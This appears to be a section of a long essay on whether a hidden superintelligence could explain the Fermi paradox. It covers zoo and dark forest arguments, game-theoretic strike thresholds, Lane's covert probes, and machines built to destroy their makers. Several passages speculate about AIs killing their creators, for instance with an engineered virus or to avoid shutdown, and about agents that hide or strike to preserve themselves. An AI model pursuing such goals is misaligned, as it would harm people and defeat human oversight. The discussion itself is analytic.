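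Suppose the machine has 100 billion galaxies and γ is 0.1. If the share of aliens with cookies goes from zero to 1%, *U* rises by a factor of 1.001, so the machine should be willing to give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 100 million. (Bostrom writes a billion, ten times what his formula gives.) He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains from this trade, that only 1% of them care about humans at all, and that those give us 1% of their attention. That leaves 100 galaxies for our benefit. An agent in the Milky Way would give up much less by sparing the Solar System, since the Sun is one of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars.

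Finally, the agent might leave other life alone because of a general ethical principle. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens, who value only their own lives or welfare, from universalist ones, who value the same things equally wherever they occur. They show that whether a universalist would harm us depends on what it values. If it wants as many lives as possible, it might replace us with beings that use our resources more efficiently. If it wants ecosystems to flourish, it might decide that Earth would be better off without people. Even one that valued civilisations might destroy ours early if it thought we would go on to destroy several others. A universalist would reliably leave us alone only if it valued something that its own intervention would spoil, such as the independent development of each world.

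### Why the stars still shine

Respect for life explains why no one has taken Earth apart, but it doesn't explain the rest of the sky. Suppose one star in a thousand has a living planet. An agent that protected every one of them would give up 250 million stars and still have 249.75 billion on which to pursue its other goals. If any of those goals were open-ended, it would use them, and we would see the result from inside our reserve, just as someone in a national park can see the lights of a city beyond its boundary. The unused starlight therefore needs an explanation of its own, and the possible goals make different predictions about it:

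| What the agent wants | Living planets | Lifeless systems | What we should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living worlds left alone, plus something open-ended | Spared | Used | Infrared sources in place of stars, in every direction |
| All of nature left alone | Spared | Spared | A natural sky |
| Living worlds left alone and unaware of it | Spared | Used only where it can disguise the use | A natural-looking sky, with leaks if the disguise is imperfect |
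| Living worlds left alone, plus something modest | Spared | Nearly all untouched | A natural sky, perhaps with a few faint sources that nobody has hidden |
| Knowledge from undisturbed worlds | Spared while useful | Depends on how much computing the study needs | Perhaps small observers near living planets |
| Something open-ended, with no interest in life | Used | Used | Nothing, since we would not be here |
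| Something modest, with no interest in life | Mostly missed | Nearly all untouched | The same as for the modest protector |

Coacher's phrase was "non-interference with nature". If nature includes dead rock and burning hydrogen, this single goal explains both why Earth still has life and why the stars still shine. But it is a much stranger goal than protecting life, because a dead asteroid has no development to disturb and nobody to wrong. The agent would also need an exception for the material it builds itself from, and if that exception were small, it would be hard to tell the agent from one with a modest goal.

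If the agent protects life and otherwise wants little, it has left the stars alone because it wants little. Its respect for life explains only why it didn't use Earth, and it would very likely have passed over Earth anyway, since it used few places and had so many others to choose from.

The remaining possibility is that the agent actively hides. It might do so for its own safety or to watch unobserved, as Lane proposes, but it might also hide out of respect for life if it thinks that merely knowing about it would change us. An agent studying how civilisations develop would have the same reason to hide, because a civilisation that could see artificial structures around the stars would no longer be developing without outside influence. Baum and colleagues suggest that hidden observers could sit among the asteroids, suppress their outgoing signals or, with enough technology, surround Earth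 with a virtual planetarium that shows us an empty universe.

The science fiction writer James Cambias argues in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) that this can't work, because a zoo needs keepers, and keepers able to operate between stars must give off heat and radio noise that we, the animals, will detect. More distant keepers need more energy to reach us and so should be even easier to see. This is a good argument against a large, busy civilisation, but it is weaker against one machine with a few small observers, since watching a planet doesn't require the energy output of a star. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, accepts that advanced aliens could disguise most of what they do, but thinks they might still be unable to stop micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, the debris of work in space, from drifting into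 the Solar System. He adds that they could hardly hide the living planets they came from, so finding many rich biospheres with no sign of technology would hint that somebody is hiding.

The agent would also have to start hiding early. According to Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), the physicist Amri Wandel has argued that aliens interested only in technological societies would need to keep out of sight for a few hundred or a few thousand years. But Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, note that the finite speed of light would make any coordinated effort to avoid contact difficult. If the agent had enclosed a star 1,000 light years away and wanted to uncover it when we built our first telescopes, news of the telescopes would take 1,000 years to reach the star, and the restored starlight would take another 1,000 to reach us.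 For a star on the far side of the galaxy, the delay would be well over 100,000 years. To show us a natural sky now, the agent must have left the stars alone, or disguised its use of them, long before anyone on Earth could have noticed. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that it must also have kept Earth off limits for billions of years, or its settlers would be living here instead of us.

De Magalhães proposes to test the zoo hypothesis by inviting any aliens watching us to reply. Anyone watching us must be monitoring our radio and television, so he would broadcast the invitation on ordinary stations, between about 40 and 850 megahertz, and ask for an answer on the same frequencies. This would be cheap and would reveal nothing that the stations don't already reveal. A reply would settle the matter, but we would learn very little from silence. An agent committed to non-interference might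 not break its rule for an invitation from one small group, an agent studying us would spoil its experiment by answering, and an indifferent one wouldn't be listening.

### Suffering and deception

One LessWrong commenter objected that it would be unethical for the agent to allow all the suffering on our planet. People die of diseases that a superintelligence could presumably cure, and animals were being eaten alive for hundreds of millions of years before people existed. On this view, a kind agent would have intervened if it were here.

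One reply in the thread asked what the alternative would be, and another said it depended on the agent's ethical system. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that even friendly contact can do harm, because powerful people on the receiving side would use whatever the visitors brought to exploit everyone else, so leaving us alone might be the least bad option. Another reader asked where an intervention would stop, and whether aliens who cured one tumour would have to keep everyone alive indefinitely, even against their will.

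These answers work better for human history than for natural history. A superintelligence could have removed a parasite from the Jurassic without upsetting any culture, and one that cared mainly about welfare would have had a long time to do it. An agent within reach of Earth is therefore unlikely to put much weight on the welfare of everything that can suffer. But the objection doesn't count against an agent that leaves other life alone because it values undisturbed development above welfare, wants information, or doesn't care.

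The other objection, from a commenter, is that the agent is already interfering with us by hiding, because it gives us the Fermi paradox and so changes what we believe about the Great Filter. Someone who sees a galaxy that seems dead may conclude that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, and may plan accordingly. If the galaxy is occupied, the agent has misled us about our prospects. Another commenter thought that an agent determined not to influence us would have removed the puzzle, for example by making us think that planets rarely form.

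Faking the rarity of planets would surely be a bigger intrusion than leaving the sky alone. A better reply returns to the comparison that the agent's makers would have had to write into its goal, with a world where the agent never existed. In that world, we would see the same empty sky and be just as puzzled by it. By keeping the sky natural, the agent leaves our beliefs as they would have been without it, but changes whether they are true. The objection therefore succeeds only against an agent that wants to be honest with us as well as to have no effect on us. Cambias makes a related complaint, that secret observers treat people like bacteria and deny them any choice about contact. An agent that valued our choices might have to reveal itself to offer us one, but it would not have to if it valued only our independence.

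### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) argued in *Nature Astronomy* that only two explanations of the silence remain. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare in the galaxy, or absent, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us, as the zoo hypothesis proposes. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think further exploration might show which is right within about 50 years.

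Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reach this conclusion by elimination, as Centauri Dreams reports. Interstellar travel looks possible within known physics, so distance alone can't keep every civilisation at home. Short lifetimes would explain the absence only if they applied to every civilisation. Some models leave parts of the galaxy unvisited throughout Earth's history, and the two accept the mathematics but find the scenario implausible. They also assume that civilisations vary in their tendency to destroy themselves or colonise. The more civilisations there have been, the more of them should be strongly expansionist, yet we see none of these.

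In his later paper, Crawford considers the optimistic assumption that one technological civilisation arises in the galaxy each year. About 10 billion would have arisen so far, roughly one for every ten stars, and all of them would have had to leave Earth alone. Neither Crawford nor his co-author is enthusiastic about the zoo hypothesis, and both think waste heat and debris would be hard to hide. In their joint paper, they acknowledge that many independent civilisations in a crowded galaxy would have to keep the same rules for the zoo. Crawford returns to this difficulty in his later paper and concludes that the optimistic estimates are probably wrong.

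Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) made the same complaint about shared rules, and suggested that Crawford and Schulze-Makuch keep the zoo hypothesis alive only because the alternative is so lonely. An article on Centauri Dreams objected to both options because they give Earth a special position, which conflicts with the Copernican principle that our place in the universe is ordinary. But the principle is a weak guide here, because if civilisations are rare, the few that exist will all find themselves alone, and there is nothing odd about being one of them.

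De Visscher's machine is a more direct challenge to Crawford and Schulze-Makuch's argument, since it is neither rare nor hiding. His explanation has trouble with waste heat, but so does the zoo hypothesis. More importantly for Coacher's question, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch use the zoo to explain how a galaxy full of civilisations could look empty. A single old superintelligence falls under their other option, that technological life is extremely rare. If only one such agent has ever existed, it can be quiet simply because it wants little, and their argument gives us no reason to think of it as a zookeeper.

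## The case that it would hide to protect itself

Coacher's second suggestion was that the agent hides to protect itself from something that could destroy it, rather than for our benefit as a zookeeper would. Hiding would then be an instrumental goal, a means of survival. Nearly any agent has a reason to survive, so we could know that this one was hiding for safety and still not know what it wanted to survive for.

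### Hiding with and without striking

An agent that wants to be safe could hide and leave everyone else alone, or it could hide and also destroy others before they become dangerous. People often use the name "dark forest" for both, but striking needs a further argument. It also adds a risk, because the agent would have to search, travel and attack, and any of these could reveal it.

The physicist Adrian Kent argues in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) that species could end up inconspicuous without planning to. If conspicuous species tend to get destroyed, most of the survivors will eventually be inconspicuous. Beatriz Gato-Rivera had already proposed an "Undetectability Conjecture", which holds that all advanced civilisations deliberately stay inconspicuous, and Kent thinks selection makes the case a little stronger. But his argument requires something that destroys conspicuous species, so the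 galaxy must contain hunters or have contained them once. Selection also acts on populations, so a single superintelligence would have to work out the danger for itself or inherit its caution from makers who had survived by being careful.

Hiding would also keep some agents from achieving much of what they want. Waste heat reveals any large use of energy, so a hidden agent must leave nearly all the starlight alone. Suppose it can take one millionth of the galaxy's light unnoticed, and that it wants as many paperclips as possible. Even if it is certain to survive in hiding, it can expect more paperclips in the open unless its chance of surviving there is below one in a million. If an agent instead has a bounded goal that a millionth of the light easily satisfies, it would gain nothing from the rest and might hide at the slightest risk. Safety is therefore a much better reason for long concealment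 if the agent's goal is bounded. An agent with an open-ended goal might hide while it was weak, but after a billion years it should have had time to become strong.

### The dark forest argument

In *The Great Silence* (1983), Brin surveyed explanations of the Fermi paradox, including "deadly probes", machines that destroy whatever life they find, which the next section discusses. In *Xenology*, he traces the idea to physics and to science fiction, including Fred Saberhagen's stories about machines called Berserkers. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gave the broader argument its name and usual form. Liu compares every civilisation to an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest, who shoots any other life he finds because he can't tell what it will do. Chao Yu presented the argument as a solution to the Fermi paradox in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2015.

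Liu begins by assuming that survival is the primary need of any civilisation. He adds that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same, so they will eventually compete for it.

Two civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions. Even if both are peaceful, each may suspect that the other is hostile, and that the other suspects the same of it. Such suspicion would give even a peaceful civilisation a reason to attack. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.

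A weak neighbour is no safer than a strong one, because its technology can develop suddenly. Liu points out that human technology arose in about 300 years, which is an explosion by the standards of the universe. If the agent is 100 light years away, the news it receives from Earth is a century old, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 1,000 years to arrive. The agent would have to predict what its target will be like after 1,100 years of further progress, almost four times as long as the period Liu describes.

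Talking doesn't solve the problem either. A hostile civilisation would send the same friendly message as a peaceful one. A question and its answer would take 200 years over that distance, and asking would reveal where the asker lives. Lane adds that tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and attack with attack, fails when neither side understands what the other's actions mean.

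So far, this argument only supports staying quiet. To justify an attack, Liu also needs the claim that whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that a target may not know its attacker exists until the attack lands, and may never learn where it came from, so it cannot hit back. Lane thinks striking first would appeal most to a civilisation that believed itself among the first in its region. One that arose later would be less likely to surprise older civilisations and more likely to expose itself by trying, so it might only hide. By this reasoning, an old superintelligence would have more reason to attack than we would.

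The agent's age also weakens the argument from sudden technological growth. If technology has a ceiling, an agent with a head start of a billion years has presumably reached it, and a newcomer with one planet could at best match its knowledge, with far fewer resources. Lane replies that no agent could know it had reached the ceiling, because simple technologies combine into complex ones in endless ways, as words combine into sentences. He adds that a weak civilisation could do harm by broadcasting the agent's location to someone stronger, perhaps by accident. The stronger party might come from another galaxy, so the agent could not be certain it was safe even after searching the whole Milky Way.

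Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, suggest a further reason for some civilisations to worry. They describe travellers who live aboard ships moving so close to the speed of light that 10,000 years pass outside for each year on board. Liu's three hundred years would be 11 days of ship time, so a dangerous rival could appear in less than two weeks. The ships would also be easy to destroy, because at that speed a one-gram pebble would hit with the energy of about 200 megatons of TNT. A superintelligence would not need to travel this way to outlive a journey, but if it ran its programs very slowly to save energy, rivals would also seem to develop very quickly.

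### A trap for two, and a possible way out

Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied game theory to this problem in *A game of stars* (2018). According to Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, they took a two-player game from the Cold War and carried it over to a first contact between civilisations. Some made-up numbers show how such a game works. Each side chooses whether to hold fire or strike, and the table gives the value of the result to the side that is choosing:

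| Its choice | If the other holds fire | If the other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 8 | 4 |

If both sides hold fire, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both strike, because the worst result is to hold fire while the other side strikes. The game has two equilibria, peace and war. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 5 from holding fire and 6 from striking, so it strikes. Game theorists call war the "risk-dominant" equilibrium for this reason. Holding fire is better only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to hold fire too, and each side knows that the other is making the same calculation.

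This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace attack each other out of fear. The superpowers could at least talk to each other, but Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think the players in a first contact could fall into the trap because they can't communicate.

Jebari reached a more hopeful conclusion with Andrea Asker in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). As Dam reports it, they argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many others we haven't seen, and that something has kept them from attacking. If each side then assumes the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap. In the table above, a side that is 90% confident the other will hold fire expects 9 from holding fire too and 7.6 from striking.

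Jebari and Asker leave open what keeps the peace, but it may be fear of witnesses. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, draws on the Cold War, in which two antagonists could destroy each other and even had a reason to strike first to disarm the other. He concludes that even irrationally aggressive civilisations can probably be deterred. Dam reports that both Korhonen and Yu warn attackers to consider witnesses they haven't detected. A perfectly hidden agent can't threaten anyone, because nobody knows it is there, but the possibility that such agents exist could make everyone else more cautious.

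How much this would reassure Coacher's superintelligence depends on what it has found. If it has come across several civilisations that left each other alone, it has evidence of restraint. If it has searched for a billion years and found only us, it has much less reason to infer that many others exist unseen.

### When nobody knows who else is there

Dam's own paper is about what an agent should do when it has located one neighbour but cannot know whether there are others. The agent wants to survive as long as possible, and it can strike the neighbour, collaborate with it, or do neither. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of this decision, ten of which assume a known set of players.

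In Dam's main example, the agent knows that its neighbour will attack it in every time step after the first. When nobody attacks, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving a step. An attack by the neighbour has a 99% chance of destroying the agent, and an attack by the agent has a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour. Dam calculates how many of the three steps, on average, the agent survives to start.

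The agent is certainly there at the start of the first step. It reaches the second with probability 0.9 whatever it does, since nobody attacks during the first. What differs is its chance of reaching the third. If it does nothing, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. If it strikes, the neighbour is gone before it can attack in nine cases out of ten, and the chance is

0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.730.

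The steps add up to 1.91 for doing neither and 2.63 for striking, so striking is better by 0.722. If nobody else is around, the agent should strike.

Now add a powerful agent that neither of them has noticed. In the world that is worst for striking, this third agent destroys the neighbour before it can attack. It then protects our agent if it held fire, and attacks it if it struck. Holding fire now gives nearly 2.8 expected steps and striking only about 1.9, so striking is worse by up to 0.9. If *w* is the probability that some unseen agent acts, striking is guaranteed to be better in expectation only while

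(1 − *w*) × 0.722 ≥ *w* × 0.9,

which means that *w* is at most 0.445. "Acts" covers attacking our agent, helping it or striking its neighbour. Dam proves the general version: if a course is better by *m* steps when no unseen agent acts, it stays better under every belief about the unseen agents exactly when

*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)),

where *a* is the chance of getting through a quiet step and *n* is the number of steps after the first. This threshold is always below one half, whether the course is striking, collaborating or doing neither. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that knows every other course would destroy it.

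Over two hundred later steps, the threshold for striking falls to 0.039. Striking gains the agent at most about 7.3 steps, because a 10% risk of destruction in every step will soon end it anyway. An unseen protector that removed this background risk could add about 179 steps, so even a small chance of one can outweigh the benefit of striking. The low threshold depends on a very generous protector. If unseen agents never help, the threshold over the same period is 0.474.

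Distance also helps the striker. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if an unseen agent can respond almost at once, and 0.768 if it is too far away for its response to arrive before the fifth step. But Dam's agent is never certain that there is no unseen agent nearby.

An agent could still reasonably strike when *w* is above the threshold, but it must also consider what unseen agents might do. If it thinks they would mostly approve, it can strike even if it is sure they exist. Dam therefore says that the results are not a recommendation for or against striking. They do show that if an agent thinks there is an even chance that unseen agents exist, no general proof based on the known neighbour alone could convince it that striking first is best.

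Dam also shows that drawing attention to yourself can sometimes be safer. Suppose a strong hostile agent can attack only once and wants to destroy as much as possible. It has located our agent, and it values an attack there at 0.891 and an attack elsewhere at 0.847. If our agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks first with a 10% chance of success. Our agent is now less likely to still be there when the strong enemy attacks, so the value of attacking it falls to 0.803 and the strong enemy attacks elsewhere. Our agent can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it shows that an attacker can't assume exposure will harm it.

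The same agent would find it hard to justify both hiding and striking. An old superintelligence with instruments throughout the galaxy might become confident that no unseen agent would respond to an attack. It could then strike with little worry, but it would also have little reason to hide. If it thinks that powerful agents may be watching, it has a good reason to hide but can't be sure that striking is safe. Hiding alone is easier to justify. It keeps away possible helpers as well as enemies, but the agent can still choose to reveal itself later, a step it could not undo.

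### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

Lane proposes a policy between hiding and immediate attack. He bases it on two goals he expects any civilisation to have, survival and resources. His argument doesn't depend on whether the civilisation is biological, and he explicitly allows for an artificial one.

The resource he has in mind is information. Robert Freitas argued similarly in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* that, unless interstellar cargo is feasible, knowledge is the most important resource and self-replicating machines would build only probes and libraries. Lane thinks the two goals together explain why an agent would watch other worlds secretly and why it wouldn't destroy them at once.

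He distinguishes strategic information from everything else worth knowing. Strategic information helps an agent in a contest with whoever it came from, and it is useful mainly if the other side doesn't know the agent has it. If you know that your opponent in rock, paper, scissors is about to play rock, you can win by playing paper, unless your opponent finds out and changes to scissors. An agent would therefore spy on a civilisation even if it had already decided to destroy it, to avoid unpleasant surprises.

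Other information gives it a reason to delay. Lane's example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his coat and socks. On a planet without hooked seeds, even advanced inhabitants might never think of it. A living planet also keeps producing new species, art and inventions, so an agent that destroyed it after one visit would lose what it might have learned later. Lane imagines a committee of Defenders, who care mainly about safety, and Explorers, who mainly want to learn. They would disagree about many things, but both could accept covert observation.

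The observers have several reasons to stay hidden. If the inhabitants discovered them, they might interfere with the work, demand knowledge in return, copy the technology or look for the agent's home. The discovery would also change their culture, making what they produced less original and so less valuable to the agent.

Lane suggests carrying out the plan with two orders of self-replicating probe. First-order probes settle on bodies that have energy and raw materials but no life to interfere with them. Each then observes the planets around it and sends second-order probes to any that look promising, preferably before a technological civilisation arises. Starting near the centre of the galaxy, the first-order probes would need to travel about 50,000 light years to reach the edge. At an average of 1% of light speed, including the time spent making copies, that would take about 5 million years.

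Lane's count of the probes is too low, though this hardly affects how long the expansion would take. He starts with 50 probes, lets each build ten more, and says that three rounds of copying would put one at the centre of each sphere of space 100 light years in radius. The third round would produce 50,000 probes, but a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick has the volume of nearly 2 million such spheres, so he needs two more rounds. At a tenth of the speed, the expansion would take about 50 million years, which is still short for an agent that expected to live for billions of years.

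The probes watch each world until the risk from its technology seems to outweigh the value of further information. The agent then "terminates" the threat. In his 2025 paper, Lane says this means doing whatever is enough to remove the danger, which may or may not involve extinction.

Lane expects such an agent to avoid large colonies. If finding one colony led an enemy to the rest, an empire of 100 worlds would be 100 times easier to find than a single world. Distant colonies might also diverge and become threats to each other. This risk is smaller for a superintelligence whose copies share a goal, and it would have reason to keep backups in several places in order to survive. But backups can be small, cold and silent, and they needn't record each other's locations.

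### Why nobody has destroyed Earth

For more than 2 billion years, Earth's atmosphere has contained gases that reveal the presence of life, as de Magalhães pointed out. That is 400 times as long as Lane's probes would take to travel from the centre of the galaxy to its edge. A hunter could have sterilised the planet when its only inhabitants were microbes, which could not have fought back.

Lane thinks the dark forest hypothesis has a serious weakness, which is that it doesn't explain why we still exist. An advanced civilisation that cared only about survival could easily find other living worlds and destroy them before they developed technology. Since many planets are billions of years older than ours and we are still here, he infers that no ancient civilisation has fully carried out this strategy. His own hypothesis is that the agent keeps a world alive while it is more informative than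 dangerous, which would explain our survival because Earth posed no danger for most of its history.

The objection is strong against a hunter with probes throughout the galaxy, but weaker against one that stays at home and attacks only when it hears radio signals. In about a century, our broadcasts have reached roughly 10,000 of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, and an attack at the speed of light could have reached us by now from only about 1,250 of them. Lane thinks listening from home would be a poor way to find threats, because dust hides many planets and a civilisation may use radio only briefly. Still, a cautious agent might accept worse information to avoid exposing its probes. There is also a selection effect, discussed in a later section, because nobody could ask this question on a planet that a hunter had sterilised.

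Lane's reply is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the agent expects to survive for another billion years. Suppose too, far too generously, that it values a year of watching Earth as much as a year of existence. It should then watch for another year only if waiting adds less than one in a billion to its risk of destruction. Nuclear weapons, spaceflight and computers would surely alarm an agent that cautious. Lane says it can safely wait if its probes could destroy us quickly. But an agent nearly certain of that has little reason to strike even now. Lane can explain why it spared us through the twentieth century but might not through the twenty-first only if its confidence drops at about the point we have reached. He thinks artificial intelligence could cause this drop by making our abilities grow too fast for the agent to predict.

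None of this applies to an agent that only hides. It would have had no reason to interfere with Earth, so it would have left the planet alone whether microbes, dinosaurs or a civilization with radio lived here.

### Whether anyone could test it

If an agent hid perfectly and had no effect on anything we can observe, the galaxy would look exactly as it would without the agent. Baum and colleagues note that, as far as humanity is concerned, invisible extraterrestrials with no impact on us could be no different from non-existent ones. Every observation is equally probable whether or not the agent exists, so no observation can change the odds that it does. Even finding a visible alien machine wouldn't show whether a perfectly hidden one also exists. Kent accepts that hypotheses of this kind may be impossible to test any time soon, and that readers who think they go beyond current science have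 an arguable point.

An agent that hides imperfectly is easier to test for than one that hides perfectly, since it still gives off heat and might leave debris. One that attacks other civilisations should be easier still, because its victims could leave ruins. If astronomers found the ruins of several civilisations that had all ended soon after inventing radio, they would have some reason to suspect an attacker.

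Lane predicts that we will receive no deliberate signals and see no widespread colonies. Both predictions have held so far, but they would also hold if the galaxy were empty. He also predicts that the agent is probably active on or near Earth, and claims that some reports of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, formerly called UFOs) are evidence for this. He concedes that most reports have natural or human explanations and that none of the evidence is decisive.

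In his earlier paper, Lane uses Bayes' rule to show how much a conclusion depends on the starting assumptions. He supposes that a hoax or mistake would produce a certain kind of well-attested report with probability 0.05, and that a real alien presence would produce one with probability 0.5. Given such a report, someone who thought the chance of an alien presence was 1% should raise it to 9.2%, and someone who started at 10% should raise it to 52.6%. The report is equally strong evidence in both cases, but it doesn't establish which starting figure is right.

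To get around this, Lane proposes a statistical test. Investigators would take a representative set of UAP reports and estimate how likely each is to be a mistake and how well some ordinary explanation fits it. They would then rank the reports by how strongly they point to aliens, and check whether the highest-ranked ones match the behaviour he expects: monitoring advanced weapons, avoiding cities, rarely returning to the same visible spot and showing themselves mainly when surprised. A clear match would support the hypothesis, and finding no match would count against it.

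However, reports could match for ordinary reasons. Military sites have radar and trained observers, so a puzzling event there is likely to leave a better record than one over a farm. The report would rank highly for that reason alone, and it would also fit the prediction that aliens watch weapons. Lane also allows that alien equipment sometimes malfunctions and that the aliens sometimes fake radar returns, so a supporter could explain away many reports that didn't match.

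## The case that it wants only to destroy its creators

Coacher's third example is an agent that cares about exterminating its creators "and nothing else". Such an agent would have no reason to harm us. It might have killed its creators before Earth had animals, and afterwards it would have no reason to come here, to hide or to enclose a star. But most machines that kill their creators would not behave like this.

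### Other machines that kill

An AI is more likely to kill its makers in pursuit of another goal than to have their destruction as its only goal. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) imagines a superintelligence that values efficient computing and regards living beings as a nuisance because they take up energy and space. It could kill them quickly with an engineered virus. An AI built to make paperclips might do the same to people who could switch it off. It would then continue making paperclips, and its expansion should be as visible as any other.

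A berserker, as in Saberhagen's stories, attacks any technological life it finds, whether or not that life built it. It might act out of fear, as in the dark forest argument, or because someone built it that way. It can never finish, since new civilisations can always arise. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) reports that Sandberg and Armstrong analysed such "deadly probes" in 2013 and judged them unlikely, because we are still alive and see no wars between probes.

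Turchin and Denkenberger also consider berserkers that lie dormant nearby until a civilisation crosses some threshold, perhaps by building a self-improving AI. Our survival doesn't rule these out, because we wouldn't be here to discuss it if the threshold had been lower. Turchin and Denkenberger add that weapons left over from an ancient war might lie around like land mines that nobody ever steps on. All of these machines would have to be near Earth to matter to us, whereas a machine that wants only its own makers dead (a creator-killer) could have stayed where it was built.

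### How such a goal could arise

The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to have this goal but gives no reason to expect it. The most plausible origin is a weapon. Garrett expects rival groups within a civilisation to weaponise AI even before it becomes superintelligent. One nation might build a machine to destroy another and describe the enemy by some feature of its body chemistry. If both nations belong to the same species, that description will also fit the builders, and the machine will kill them after it kills the enemy.

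A deterrent could also destroy its creators. A machine built to kill everyone if its owners come under attack deters best if nobody can call it off, but then a false alarm would be enough to trigger it. A programming error could have the same effect, because a machine meant to maximise its makers' chance of survival would minimise it if someone reversed a sign.

It is harder to explain why the machine would want nothing else. People who build weapons usually want them to obey orders, protect their own side and be ready for the next war. An AI that wants only to destroy its creators must have lost these other goals or never had them, so we should expect such AIs to be far rarer than ones that kill their creators for some further purpose.

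Damage might explain why an AI would have such a narrow goal. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a civilisation's AI could crash and leave behind semi-intelligent remnants that single-mindedly pursue absurd goals. But they think such remnants would probably still develop into a wave of self-replicating probes.

### Whether anyone is left

Once the machine has killed everyone it can find, it still can't be certain that it has killed everyone. Suppose it puts the chance of a survivor at 1%, and that one more search of its home system would find and kill any survivor nine times out of ten. If that search finds nobody, Bayes' rule reduces the chance to

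(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00101,

or about one in a thousand. Each further search that finds nobody divides the doubt by roughly ten. After ten searches it is about one in a trillion, but it never reaches zero. If the machine's goal is to maximise the probability that nobody survives, an eleventh search improves its prospects by 0.9 trillionths. That is a tiny gain, but the machine wants nothing else and has no better use for its energy.

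Real doubt would shrink more slowly. Someone who had escaped nine searches would probably escape a tenth of the same kind, so the machine would have to try new methods and new places. A ship might also have left before the killing began. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could be anywhere within 100 light years after 1,000 years, a region of roughly 10,000 stars, and almost anywhere in the galaxy after a million. If the machine thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that such a ship existed, and that all 10,000 stars were equally likely destinations, it would still send a probe to any one of them, even though the probe would have at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of finding the ship.

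It might also worry that someone else could bring its makers back. Turchin and Denkenberger propose that people could store information about humanity in cold craters near the Moon's poles, so that aliens might one day resurrect us. They note that our radio signals also carry a lot of information about us. A creator-killer could destroy an archive in a crater, but it could never catch a broadcast already travelling at the speed of light. It could only reach the possible listeners and stop them from rebuilding its makers.

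A creator-killer with this goal would therefore spread through the galaxy almost as a paperclip maker would, and might treat strangers much as a berserker would. It wouldn't need every star's energy, because small probes can search. But the surest way to check that nobody is hiding inside a planet is to take the planet apart. The machine would have detected life on Earth long ago from the atmosphere, and it could not easily be certain that this life had no connection with its makers (the section after next discusses what would count as a connection). Earth is still intact, which is good evidence against an old creator-killer that keeps trying to reduce its doubt.

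A creator-killer goes quiet only if its goal includes a rule for when to stop. A commenter on *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy* suggested one for a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. Its builders might have persuaded it to accept some threshold of certainty, so that it wouldn't "eat the universe" to prove it had counted correctly. In the example above, a creator-killer that stops when its doubt falls below one in a million would stop after the fifth search.

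If the rule tells the machine to maximise the probability that its doubt is below one in a million, the machine has a reason to check its arithmetic forever. To stop, it needs an instruction to stop acting, or a goal that ends in some other way, such as a list of targets or a deadline. People who build weapons have an ordinary reason to include such an instruction, since they don't want the war to continue after they have won. But we would then have to believe that they specified the stopping rule correctly while making a disastrous mistake about the target.

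A machine that has stopped also has no further reason to protect itself. Another commenter pointed out that a rare event such as a gamma-ray burst could destroy a lone AI that had killed its makers, whereas biological life has had billions of years to adapt to such events. The machine would have had a reason to keep backups before it finished, but after a billion idle years it may well have broken down, in which case Coacher's question no longer applies to it. A machine told to guard against its makers' return would have to keep itself in repair, so it is more likely to have lasted.

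### AI as a Great Filter

The machine's survival weakens a popular explanation of the silence, that AI is the Great Filter that stops civilisations from spreading. Garrett argues that AI advances much faster than space travel. Superintelligence could be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If other civilisations develop in the same order, disaster strikes each one while it still lives on a single planet. He infers that a civilisation that communicates by radio typically lasts 100 to 200 years.

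He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation. He estimates that the galaxy gains about 0.1 planets suited to life each year. For the combined chance that life, intelligence and technology follow, he uses another 0.1, which he acknowledges is highly optimistic. The number of civilisations using radio in the galaxy at any one time is then

*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

which gives one or two. We should not be surprised that our radio telescopes have missed them.

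But this calculation excludes a civilisation once its radio stops, even though a superintelligence that killed the broadcasters would still exist. On Garrett's figures, a new civilisation arises every 100 years. If that rate had held for the galaxy's 10 billion years, 100 million civilisations would have arisen. If only one in a hundred had built a superintelligence that outlived it, there would have been a million superintelligences, each with time to spread.

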